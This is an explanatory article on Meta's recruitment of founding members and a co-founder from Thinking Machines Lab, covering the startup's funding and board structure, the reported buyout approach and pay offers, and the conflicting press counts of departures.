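# Meta's hiring of founding members from Thinking Machines Lab in April 2026

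## What are Thinking Machines Lab and Meta Superintelligence Labs?

In April 2026 Business Insider reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had hired Joshua Gross, an engineer who helped build the first product of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. Days later Business Insider reported that Meta had also hired Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang from the same startup. By 21 April five founding members, including a co-founder, had gone to Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

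Thinking Machines Lab is a San Francisco company of about a hundred people. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it in February 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Gross joined, is the division that Meta created in June 2025 to hold its AI research and model development. Fortune (2025) described it that August as an operation of thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers.

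### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, led the development of ChatGPT, and resigned in September 2024, telling colleagues that she wanted to pursue "my own exploration". Investors were interested within a month. In *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile for the venture firm Contrary, Veeravalli cites people close to Murati who said she had no clear product vision at that stage. Murati focused on recruiting researchers, especially from OpenAI.

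Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in a blog post on 18 February 2025, with a team of 29. Accounts differ on how many of them came from OpenAI. Goldman (2025) identified "at least seven" in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*. Reuters put the share at roughly two-thirds in *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (2025), and the software company Weights & Biases counted 21 in a blog post, *Thinking Machines Lab*. The others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French lab Mistral. Some of the people Meta later recruited from the startup had worked at Meta before.

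Murati became chief executive. Barret Zoph, a vice president of research at OpenAI who had left on the same day as Murati, became chief technology officer. John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and then spent about five months at its rival Anthropic, became chief scientist.

Thinking Machines Lab states its aim as making AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It says that a few top labs hold most of the knowledge of how to train these systems, and that everyone else finds them hard to adapt to their own needs. The company promised to publish papers, technical posts and code. Axios, in *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), contrasted this with other startups founded by OpenAI veterans, such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which it saw as more single-mindedly focused on building AI more powerful than humans. The difference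 is real, but Thinking Machines Lab also commits to building models "at the frontier of capabilities" and lists the quality of its computing infrastructure as a top priority, so it needed much the same engineers as other AI labs.

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning customizes an existing model by training it further on new data, for instance to make a general model good at one kind of legal or chemical question. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Tinker, the product Gross helped build, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on Thinking Machines Lab's computers.

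Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2025), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Murati's voting power sets the startup apart more than its legal form does, since OpenAI and Anthropic have the same form.

In spring 2025, while the company was still raising money, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* described documents that prospective investors had received. Under the proposed terms, Murati's board vote would equal the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. With four other directors holding one vote each, she would have five of the nine votes. If investors later added three more directors, she would have eight of fifteen. The arrangement is meant to preserve her majority however many seats are added. In an ordinary startup, each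 funding round tends to bring another investor onto the board, until the founders can be outvoted.

Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, asked other venture investors about Murati's power to outvote the board. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, an investor for 25 years, had seen such a clause only once before, within the previous month. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, because the other directors lose any real say in decisions "such as when to sell the company". The Information also reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. Thinking Machines Lab declined Garfinkle's request for comment on these terms. *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, published later by Built In, described Murati's power to outvote the board as a settled feature of the company.

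A sale needs the board's approval, and on these terms that means a buyer needs Murati's approval. But she cannot use a board vote to stop an individual engineer from accepting an offer elsewhere.

In July 2025, Thinking Machines Lab said it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Accel, ServiceNow and Jane Street joined. The company was five months old and had no product to sell, Reuters reported in *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*. This was a seed round, a startup's first substantial funding, which is usually a few million dollars. In *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, Hinchliffe (2025) called it the largest seed round in the history of venture capital.

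Some reports give the valuation as $10 billion instead of $12 billion. Bloomberg specified in *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) that $10 billion was the value before the investment. Adding the $2 billion of new cash gives $12 billion.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures gave Garfinkle one rationale for investing in a company with no product. If things went badly, a company such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars just to get the staff, and the investors would recover their capital. If things went well, they would own a piece of the next Google. Butler was explaining why someone might accept the terms, and there is no evidence that the actual investors reasoned this way. Still, his argument shows how much of the $12 billion valuation could depend on Murati and the team, and investors could recover their capital through such a sale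 only if the team was still there.

### Co-founders, founding members and later employees

Reports on departures from Thinking Machines Lab use "co-founder", "founding member" and "founding team" loosely, and the number who left varies a good deal depending on the term.

Lightspeed, an investor in the company, lists six co-founders on its page *Thinking Machines*: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. All six had worked at OpenAI.

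A founding member is anyone on the founding-team list that Thinking Machines Lab once published on its website. At launch, the list included all 29 people at the company, most of whom held ordinary research and engineering positions. Some put "founding team" in their job titles. The Org, a staff directory, lists Jacob Menick, who had co-led the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as "Member Of Technical Staff, Founding Team". A founding member joined early but did not necessarily start the company or run any part of it.

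Later employees can outrank most founding members. For example, Soumith Chintala, the creator of the widely used machine-learning software PyTorch, joined Thinking Machines Lab from Meta after the launch and became chief technology officer in January 2026.

The co-founders are only some of the founding members, so an accurate headline can still mislead. When three people left for OpenAI in January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described all three as members of the founding team, then explained that two were officially co-founders and the third was not. The Next Web counted nine departures from the founding group by April 2026, five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI, and concluded that Murati's company had lost "the majority of the team it was built around". That is not a majority by either count.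 Nine out of 29 founding members is less than a third, and the share is even lower if the company added names to its list after the launch. Three of the six co-founders had left, which is half.

The founding team whose shares reportedly carry extra votes may be yet another group, since Garfinkle describes it as including advisers. Below, "founding member" means someone on the website's list.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

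Meta's standing in AI had rested on Llama, its family of free, open-weight models. The fourth generation, released in April 2025, met what The Next Web called a "lukewarm reception." The Next Web also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said publicly that the team had "fudged" some of the results. Within three months of the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reorganized Meta's whole AI effort.

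In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that Meta intended to lead. Bloomberg, in *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025), described superintelligence as systems that can complete tasks as well as or better than humans, a lower bar than many researchers would set. Zuckerberg did not present the change as a fix, so its link to Llama 4 is partly an inference from timing. The link is best supported for a later step. The Next Web reports that Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, the team responsible for Llama, after the model's poor reception.

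The reorganization began in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data that others use to train their models. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as its first chief AI officer. Meta put Wang in charge of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included all of Meta's existing AI research and product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to work alongside Wang.

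In August Wang divided the organization into four groups. The table is based on the accounts of Wang's memo in Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* and ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*.

| Group | Leaders in August 2025 | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest language models |
| FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research |
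| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models and research into Meta's consumer products |
| MSL Infrastructure | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | The chips, data centers and software that the other groups need |

TBD Lab is small, and its name, short for "to be determined", began as a placeholder. LeCun founded FAIR in 2013, and it had long worked with considerable independence. Under the memo, FAIR was to become "an innovation engine for MSL", with many of its ideas feeding into TBD Lab's large training runs, according to passages quoted in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the infrastructure teams. LeCun, a 65-year-old Turing Award winner, left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang.

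While reorganizing its existing staff, Meta was also hiring at a pace that alarmed its rivals. At the end of June, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported Meta's hiring of four OpenAI researchers, including the head of OpenAI's perception team. Days later, Jackson (2025) counted eleven recruits in the new group: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. One of the seven from OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on the original ChatGPT. In July, Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the group (Fortune, 2025).

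The best-known figure from this campaign, offers of $100 million, came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in how the story sounded. Altman had also said that the offers were failing, but Fortune (2025) noted that this was at least partly wrong once the four researchers had left. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, compared losing them to a home burglary.

Thinking Machines Lab launched with a staff of about thirty, some twenty of whom had worked at OpenAI. That made it an obvious place for Meta to look next, and in 2025 Zuckerberg tried to buy the whole company.

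## Did Meta try to buy Thinking Machines Lab, and what did it offer the staff?

Zuckerberg very probably raised the idea of buying Thinking Machines Lab in the first half of 2025, but it is less clear whether he made a formal offer. No reporter with sources on the talks is known to have given a price. The "$1 billion bid" in many later articles is probably a garbled account of a pay package that Meta offered to one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch.

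### The approach to Murati

The Verge reported on 20 June 2025 that Zuckerberg had recently discussed buying three AI startups: Murati's; Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. According to the column, which Digitpatrox reposted as *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence*, none of the talks reached "the formal offer stage", for reasons that included disagreements over price and strategy. Because that sentence covers all three companies, it does not establish why the talks with Murati failed. The companies' spokespeople declined to comment or did not reply in time. Reuters repeated the news the same day in a one-line brief, *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025), with no reporting of its own.

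Six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal published a blunter account, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). It reported that Zuckerberg had contacted Murati "a few months ago" and offered to buy her company, and that after she said no, he responded with a "full-scale raid" on her staff. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines Lab.

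These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Purchases of startups usually begin with a conversation between chief executives, and a written offer with a price goes to the board later. If Zuckerberg told Murati that he wanted to buy the company and she refused on the spot, then he "offered to buy" it even though the talks never reached a formal offer. Stone's statement, as the Journal paraphrased it, is about August 2025, and he did not say that Zuckerberg had never asked. By that August, Murati had refused and had raised $2 billion elsewhere, and Meta may well have lost interest.

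If Stone did mean to deny the whole episode, he was contradicting both the Journal and Infinity Compliance's later account of the startup's troubles, *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, which also mentions that Meta had discussed buying the company. The account describes a meeting on 12 January 2026 between Murati and Zoph, Metz and a leading researcher, Sam Schoenholz. The three men were unhappy with the company's direction and had urged her to strike a deal. The discussions with Meta may have been those from 2025 or a later round. Either way, not everyone at the top of the company agreed with Murati's refusal, at least by that winter.

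The accounts differ on who ended the talks. The Journal reports that Murati turned Zuckerberg down, while The Verge reports that the negotiations failed over terms. What happened at Safe Superintelligence gives the Journal's version some indirect support. The Journal reports that Sutskever also rebuffed an offer from Zuckerberg, who then recruited the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross (not the Joshua Gross who left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026). So Zuckerberg approached a startup's owner and then its staff more than once that year.

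### Where the $1 billion price came from

The Journal's article gives no purchase price. It mentions a billion dollars twice, in the headline, which is about a job offer, and in a sentence about the "billion-dollar package" for Tulloch. Because the article opens with the offer to buy the company and gets to Tulloch's package two paragraphs later, someone rewriting it in a hurry could easily attach the number to the wrong offer.

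By 6 August 2025, five days after the Journal's article appeared, Bizz Buzz's *Mira Murati Rejected $1 Billion from Meta* (2025) described a "$1 billion acquisition offer" for the startup and a separate offer to Tulloch of up to $1.5 billion. Oneindia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1.5 Billion Offer Rejected by Mira Murati’s AI Cofounder* attributes the $1 billion purchase price to the Journal. In April 2026, The Next Web still wrote that Zuckerberg had "reportedly offered roughly $1 billion" for the whole company. Five months later, the same outlet's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* retold the story without giving a price.

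The $1 billion figure is also hard to believe because it would have been a tenth of the startup's valuation before the July 2025 investment. It would also mean that Zuckerberg offered $1 billion for a company with about 50 employees, and then up to $1.5 billion to hire one of them.

Meta may still have opened with a low bid, and The Verge mentioned disagreements over price, but the claim of a "$1 billion bid" is unsupported.

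### The offers to the staff

Jin and Hagey report that in the weeks after Murati refused, Zuckerberg sounded out more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. Wired had reported parts of the story a few days before they did. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), Wired's sources described packages ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years and said that nobody had accepted.

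That range is misleading about the typical offer. According to Wired's breakdown, relayed by Asianet Newsable, one offer exceeded $1 billion and all the others were between $200 million and $500 million over four years. The largest almost certainly went to Tulloch, since the Journal named him as Zuckerberg's chief target and described an offer of that size.

The table compares these offers with reported packages for two researchers who did join Meta that summer. The figures for Matt Deitke, then 24, come from Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), which took them from the New York Times. Those for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, come from TechRepublic and Axios. The yearly averages for Deitke and for the Thinking Machines Lab offers are the totals divided by the number of years, and actual payments may have varied from year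 to year.

| Recipient | Reported package | Average per year | Result in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang (Apple) | More than $200 million over several years | Tens of millions | Joined Meta |
| Matt Deitke (Allen Institute for AI) | $250 million over four years | About $63 million | Joined Meta |
| Most recipients at Thinking Machines Lab | $200–500 million over four years | $50–125 million | Refused |
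| Andrew Tulloch (Thinking Machines Lab) | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Up to $250 million | Refused |

The offers at Thinking Machines Lab were therefore large, but most of them, though not Tulloch's, were in line with what Meta was reportedly paying elsewhere.

Meta objected to some of the reports more than others. Stone wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that Wired's reporting "isn't right in various ways". He said that Meta had made offers "only to a handful of people" at the startup, and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off". He gave no corrected figures. According to Zafar's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent*, Stone also wondered who was "spinning this narrative".

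Stone's "handful" and the Journal's "more than a dozen" may both be right, if Meta approached more than a dozen people but made offers to only a handful. In that case, fewer people turned down hundreds of millions of dollars than most retellings imply, perhaps five or so.

He was more dismissive of the Journal's account of Tulloch's package, which he called "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Stone also said Wired's report of packages of up to $300 million over four years for other recruits was false. In a July interview that Zafar cites, Zuckerberg disputed reports that Meta had offered researchers $200 million. Lucas Beyer, a recruit from OpenAI's Zurich office, said the $100 million signing bonus attributed to him and two colleagues was "fake news".

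Still, Stone's statement shows that Meta made several offers at Thinking Machines Lab and that one was much bigger than the rest. The exact amounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have been on the startup's side, and a huge refused offer makes a startup look good. But The Verge's reporter had written in June, before either of the big stories about Thinking Machines Lab, that industry insiders found nine-figure and even ten-figure offers believable, because OpenAI's rising valuation had already made some of its senior people that rich.

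### Why the staff refused at first

Jin and Hagey wrote on 1 August that Tulloch had said no and that "none of his colleagues left either". The reported reasons come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Zafar's summary of Wired's article, staff at Thinking Machines Lab had doubts about working under Alexandr Wang and feared they would end up building AI products for Facebook and Instagram, when they wanted to work on something broader. Meta was spending billions on its new division, and some expected the company would soon want the money back.

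The Journal put more weight on loyalty to Murati. Many of the staff had followed her from OpenAI, where they knew her as a manager with little ego. She kept the hierarchy flat, giving even senior researchers the title "Member of Technical Staff".

Money may also have given the founding team a reason to stay, though the reports cover this less. They held shares in a company that investors had just valued at $12 billion. Nobody has published individual stakes, so how their shares compared with Meta's offers is unknown.

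Commentators made much of the refusals, and TechRepublic took them as a sign that Murati's team valued independence above any amount of money. But a few weeks without a departure was weak evidence that the team could not be split. The Journal reported that Meta had contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least 10, or very roughly one in ten. At that rate, Meta would have had about a one-in-four chance of hiring nobody from a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab. The comparison is not fair, though, because Meta's offers to the startup's staff seem to have been larger than most of those it made at OpenAI.

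Jin and Hagey also name two people whom Zuckerberg had managed to hire from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had previously spent years at Meta, as had Tulloch.

### Andrew Tulloch

Tulloch is an Australian who studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and then at Cambridge. He worked on machine learning at Facebook for 18 months before Cambridge, and afterwards joined the company's AI research group in California. He rose to distinguished engineer, one of its highest technical ranks. Mike Vernal, a former Facebook executive, told Jin and Hagey that people there knew him as "an extreme genius".

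Tulloch had turned down an earlier offer from OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, tried to hire him in February 2016 as one of its first employees. Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was making $800,000 a year at Facebook and was "very close to saying yes", but was worried about the pay cut. OpenAI was then offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Tulloch joined OpenAI only in 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success and the company's valuation had risen sharply. The Next Web reports that, according to his website, he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 there. He then left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab.

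In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg and Wang both messaged him repeatedly, asking him to come back. According to the Journal, the package they offered might have reached $1.5 billion over six years or more, but only "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance".

Those conditions can greatly change what an offer is worth. For example, a hypothetical package might include shares worth $900 million at the current price and bonuses of up to $150 million. If the share price rose by half and the person earned every bonus, the package would be worth $1.5 billion. If the price fell by a third and the person earned no bonus, it would be worth $600 million. The actual mix of shares, bonuses and salary in Tulloch's offer is not public, so there is no way to calculate what it would have paid in an ordinary year for Meta's stock.

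It is unclear what kind of stock was involved. Axios wrote that Meta's packages for AI recruits often relied heavily on stock options and could lose much of their value if the share price dropped. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays nothing unless the market price ends up higher, whereas a plain grant of shares keeps most of its value through a modest fall. Stone told the Journal that any compensation package depends on the stock rising, which would be literally true of options but only loosely true of shares.

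Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns granted shares over time. Employees who leave early normally lose any shares they have not yet earned, so a package that runs for at least six years pays out in full only to someone who stays for the whole period.

Tulloch refused this offer, but on Friday 10 October 2025 he told colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab that he was leaving. The Journal reported the next day that he was going to Meta. PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise* noted that his departure came only days after the startup launched Tinker. A spokeswoman for Thinking Machines Lab said that he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". She called his work "foundational" and said the company was "committed to finishing what we started together", according to The American Bazaar. Shah, writing for Reuters, could not immediately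 verify the report, and Meta did not respond to a request for comment. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, later confirmed that he had joined Meta, where he worked in TBD Lab.

The reason he changed his mind between August and October is not known. Meta may have improved its terms, or he may have wanted to see Tinker released before he left, but "personal reasons" could also mean many other things. The Tinker explanation has a little support, since Albergotti reports that he later put off leaving Meta until it had launched its Muse models and assistant in September 2026.

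The pay Tulloch accepted is also unknown. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's 2026 reporting, says he rejected the package worth up to $1.5 billion and joined some months later for undisclosed pay. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* likewise says his actual pay is unknown. Albergotti plausibly describes him as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry but gives no amount.

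Several articles have nonetheless reported the refused offer as his actual pay. In April 2026 The Next Web wrote that he had left for Meta "with a compensation package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years", and added that this might be the most expensive individual hire in the industry's history. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* made the same mistake that September, saying Meta had hired him on a package reportedly worth that much, even though its own summary says he initially turned it down.

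He did not collect $1.5 billion under the terms the Journal described, because he announced his departure from Meta eleven months after leaving Thinking Machines Lab. Even if Meta had renewed the same offer and he had earned it evenly over six years, with every bonus and the best possible share price, he would have earned about $230 million in eleven months.

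## Whom did Meta hire, and how many were founding members?

By the end of April 2026, Meta had hired about eight people from Thinking Machines Lab, seven of them founding members. Most of what is known comes from three Business Insider reports. The first, in mid-April, covered Joshua Gross. The second, a few days later, added Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang. The third, in May, tallied all the departures. Other outlets mostly repeated one of these reports, and many of the contradictions in the coverage arose because writers had read different ones.

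### Joshua Gross

Gross is the best documented of the four. He is a software engineer who had worked at both Meta and OpenAI before he joined Murati, so he was returning to a former employer, as Tulloch had done in October. At Thinking Machines Lab he was a "founding member of the technical staff", according to Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*. Ziyauddin (2026), in *Meta Hires Fifth Talent From Mira Murati’s Startup*, mistakenly calls him a co-founder at one point, but he is not among the six co-founders Lightspeed lists.

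Gross worked mainly on Tinker, the startup's service for fine-tuning open-weight models. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The American Bazaar, he wrote that he "had a blast" shaping the product's early vision. He had helped build and ship it from scratch. The Next Web writes that he joined Meta "after building Tinker", which gives him more credit than he seems to claim.

Gross joined Meta in March 2026, according to the LinkedIn profile that Infinity Compliance cites. The news came out in mid-April (Ziyauddin's article is dated 16 April), when Gross had already been at Meta for about two to six weeks.

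Gross's LinkedIn profile lists him in Meta's engineering leadership, and The Next Web and Ziyauddin both write that he leads engineering teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither identifies the teams, so it is unclear whether he works on training models, on the computers that run them, or on products. None of these accounts quotes Meta. A LinkedIn profile is good evidence of where someone works and roughly when they started, because colleagues would notice a false entry, but it is weaker evidence of how much the job matters, because people write their own descriptions.

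### Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang

Much less is known about the other three. Business Insider reported that Meta had hired them, but later coverage focused more on the total number of hires than on the individuals. The American Bazaar's summary of the May tally, for example, names only Gross of the four. It is not established what each of the other three built at Thinking Machines Lab or which part of Meta each joined.

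The dates of their moves are also unknown. Business Insider's report shows only that Meta had hired them by the second half of April. Gross's move took weeks to become public, and theirs may have too, so one or more of them could have joined Meta before he did.

Filling in their careers from a web search is risky because several machine-learning researchers publish under the name Tianyi Zhang, and the other two names are not unique either. A paper or past job under one of these names is evidence about the person Meta hired only if something else connects the two.

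### The departures before April

Tulloch was the first founding member known to have left for Meta. *Andrew Tulloch leaves Thinking Machines Lab for Meta* (Çıtak, 2025) covered the move on 13 October 2025, three days after Tulloch told his colleagues. Infinity Compliance dates the move to August, when he was in the news for refusing Meta's offer.

The next departures, three months later, were to OpenAI. On 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced on X that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were joining. She wrote that this had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

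Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told her staff that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a report in the tech publication Core Memory that Kahn and Goldman cite. In a memo to OpenAI staff, which Bloomberg obtained, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

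On Thursday 15 January, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving. Kahn and Goldman wrote that Guy was going to OpenAI but didn't say where O'Connell was going. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy make four, so O'Connell was apparently going somewhere else.

OpenAI hired Jolene Parish, a cybersecurity specialist, in February, according to Infinity Compliance. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak reportedly joined Meta the same month. Their moves attracted little attention, and The Next Web's article on Meta's hiring from the startup names neither of them. It says that, of the people who left, Tulloch and Gross have the best-documented destinations and roles.

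Devendra Chaplot, another former Meta employee, left Thinking Machines Lab but did not return to Meta. He wrote on X on 13 March that he was joining SpaceX and xAI, "working closely with Elon and team to build superintelligence", in a post that NewsX reproduces. The two were a single employer because SpaceX had bought xAI that winter. New India Abroad describes Chaplot as a founding team member who joined Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and had earlier been a research scientist at Mistral and at FAIR, Meta's long-term research group.

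Gross moved in the same month as Chaplot. The available dates do not show which of them left first.

### Why some articles counted five and others seven

The table lists the named departures in order, up to the end of April 2026. A status marked "probably" or "possibly" is an inference from the totals, explained after the table.

| Name | Status at Thinking Machines Lab | Went to | Date of move | Source |
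|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Meta | October 2025 | Shah; Çıtak |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder | OpenAI | January 2026 | Bloomberg; Kahn and Goldman |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI | January 2026 | Bloomberg; Kahn and Goldman |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding member | OpenAI | January 2026 | Bloomberg; Kahn and Goldman |
| Lia Guy | Probably a founding member | OpenAI | January 2026 | Kahn and Goldman |
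| Ian O'Connell | Possibly a founding member | Not known; apparently not OpenAI | January 2026 | Kahn and Goldman; The Decoder |
| Jolene Parish | Probably a founding member | OpenAI | February 2026 | Infinity Compliance |
| Christian Gibson | Probably a founding member | Meta | February 2026 | Unattributed reports |
| Noah Shpak | Probably a founding member | Meta | February 2026 | Unattributed reports |
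| Devendra Chaplot | Founding member | xAI | Announced 13 March 2026 | NewsX; New India Abroad |
| Joshua Gross | Founding member | Meta | March 2026, reported in mid-April | Infinity Compliance |
| Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang | Two founding members and one other employee | Meta | Not known; reported in April 2026 | Business Insider |

When the news about Gross came out, headlines called him the "fifth". Ziyauddin explains this as the fifth member of the founding team to join Meta. Infinity Compliance, citing the same Business Insider report, says he was the fifth founding member to leave the startup. That cannot be right, because Tulloch, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Chaplot had all left or announced that they were leaving by the middle of March. The mistake is easy to miss because Gross does come fifth if you count only the best-known exits, which were Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

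Business Insider's later count confirms Ziyauddin's version. In May it counted seven founding members at Meta, five at OpenAI and one at xAI, according to The American Bazaar, which adds that Meta had also hired "a star AI researcher" from the startup. That makes eight hires in all. If five founding members had joined Meta by the time of the first report, adding Jen, Lu and Zhang also gives eight. Two of those three would then be founding members, and the third would be the star researcher.

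Tulloch is almost certainly one of Meta's seven, rather than the star researcher counted separately from them. The thirteen departures Business Insider counted include three of the six co-founders, who can only be Zoph, Metz and Tulloch, and Zoph and Metz were at OpenAI. The totals are not enough to identify which of Jen, Lu and Zhang was not on the founding list.

The Next Web still put the number at five on 21 April. It called Gross "the most recent departure", so it was evidently using Business Insider's first report. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, a TechCrunch article from late April, gives the newer number, seven, and attributes it to a Business Insider report from the week before. It also describes Meta as "picking off TML's founders one by one", which is imprecise, since only one of the seven was a co-founder.

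The Next Web's total of nine departures to all destinations is also low. Business Insider counted about thirteen a few weeks later, but the four additional people had probably already left by the time of The Next Web's count. Two of them are from the April trio. The other two are at OpenAI, where The Next Web had counted only Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. The obvious candidates are Guy and Parish, who had left in January and February. This is also the reason to think both were on the founding list.

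### Who was the fifth?

Tulloch, Gibson, Shpak and Gross are four, so a fifth founding member must have joined Meta by mid-April without attracting much notice.

The best candidate is Ian O'Connell, by elimination. Business Insider's figures for the three destinations add up to thirteen, the same as its total, so by its count no founding member went anywhere else. Chaplot is the one at xAI, and Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy and Parish are the five at OpenAI. If O'Connell was a founding member and was not still between jobs, he must therefore have gone to Meta.

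That argument has several weak points. Kahn and Goldman call O'Connell a researcher and do not mention the founding team. The American Bazaar gives the total only as "around 13", so there could be one more person who retired or started a company. If the five at OpenAI include someone the press never named, Guy or Parish may not have been a founding member, which would weaken the elimination further. O'Connell is a reasonable guess for the fifth recruit, but no account cited here places him at Meta.

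The fifth founding member could also be one of the April trio. If Business Insider already knew in mid-April that Lu, for example, had moved, it might have counted Lu before naming Lu. But then the trio would have added only one more founding member, making the total six unless another unnamed person had joined. The simpler reading is that the fifth was someone else.

### Had the startup lost most of its founding team?

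The Next Web was wrong to say that the startup had lost most of its founding team, because the nine departures it counted were not a majority. Thirteen departures are still not a majority, though they are closer to one.

The size of the founding team is uncertain. The launch list had 29 names, but FutureSearch, a research company that has studied where senior AI staff work, puts the founding team at 42. Presumably the startup added names to its list in the months after the launch. FutureSearch writes that roughly a third of the team had left by mid-2026, and The American Bazaar also says "around a third". Thirteen out of 42 is 31%, which is consistent with both reports, but they are not independent because both go back to Business Insider's May article. By July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's home page named no staff and described them only by the products they had worked on, such as ChatGPT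 and PyTorch.

The next table shows the share that had left under each definition. The figures for the launch team are upper limits because they include all the leavers, some of whom may not have been among the original 29.

| Group | Nine departures (The Next Web, April) | Thirteen departures (Business Insider, May) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 people announced at launch | At most 31% | At most 45% |
| 42 people on the longer list | 21% | 31% |
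| Six co-founders | 50% | 50% |

A majority would have meant at least 15 departures from the shorter list or 22 from the longer one.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%. Thinking Machines Lab had kept about 69% of its longer founding list about fifteen months after the launch, which would put it close to OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the article does not give the period covered by its retention figures, and founding members of a young company usually have more reason to stay than ordinary researchers do. Still, it suggests that the losses were less unusual than a phrase like "systematic talent raid" implies.

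Co-founders left at a higher rate than the others on the longer list. Half of them had left by May, including the chief technology officer, compared with ten of the other 36 people (28%). If "founding team" means the handful of people who led the company, it was fair to say in April that half of it had left.

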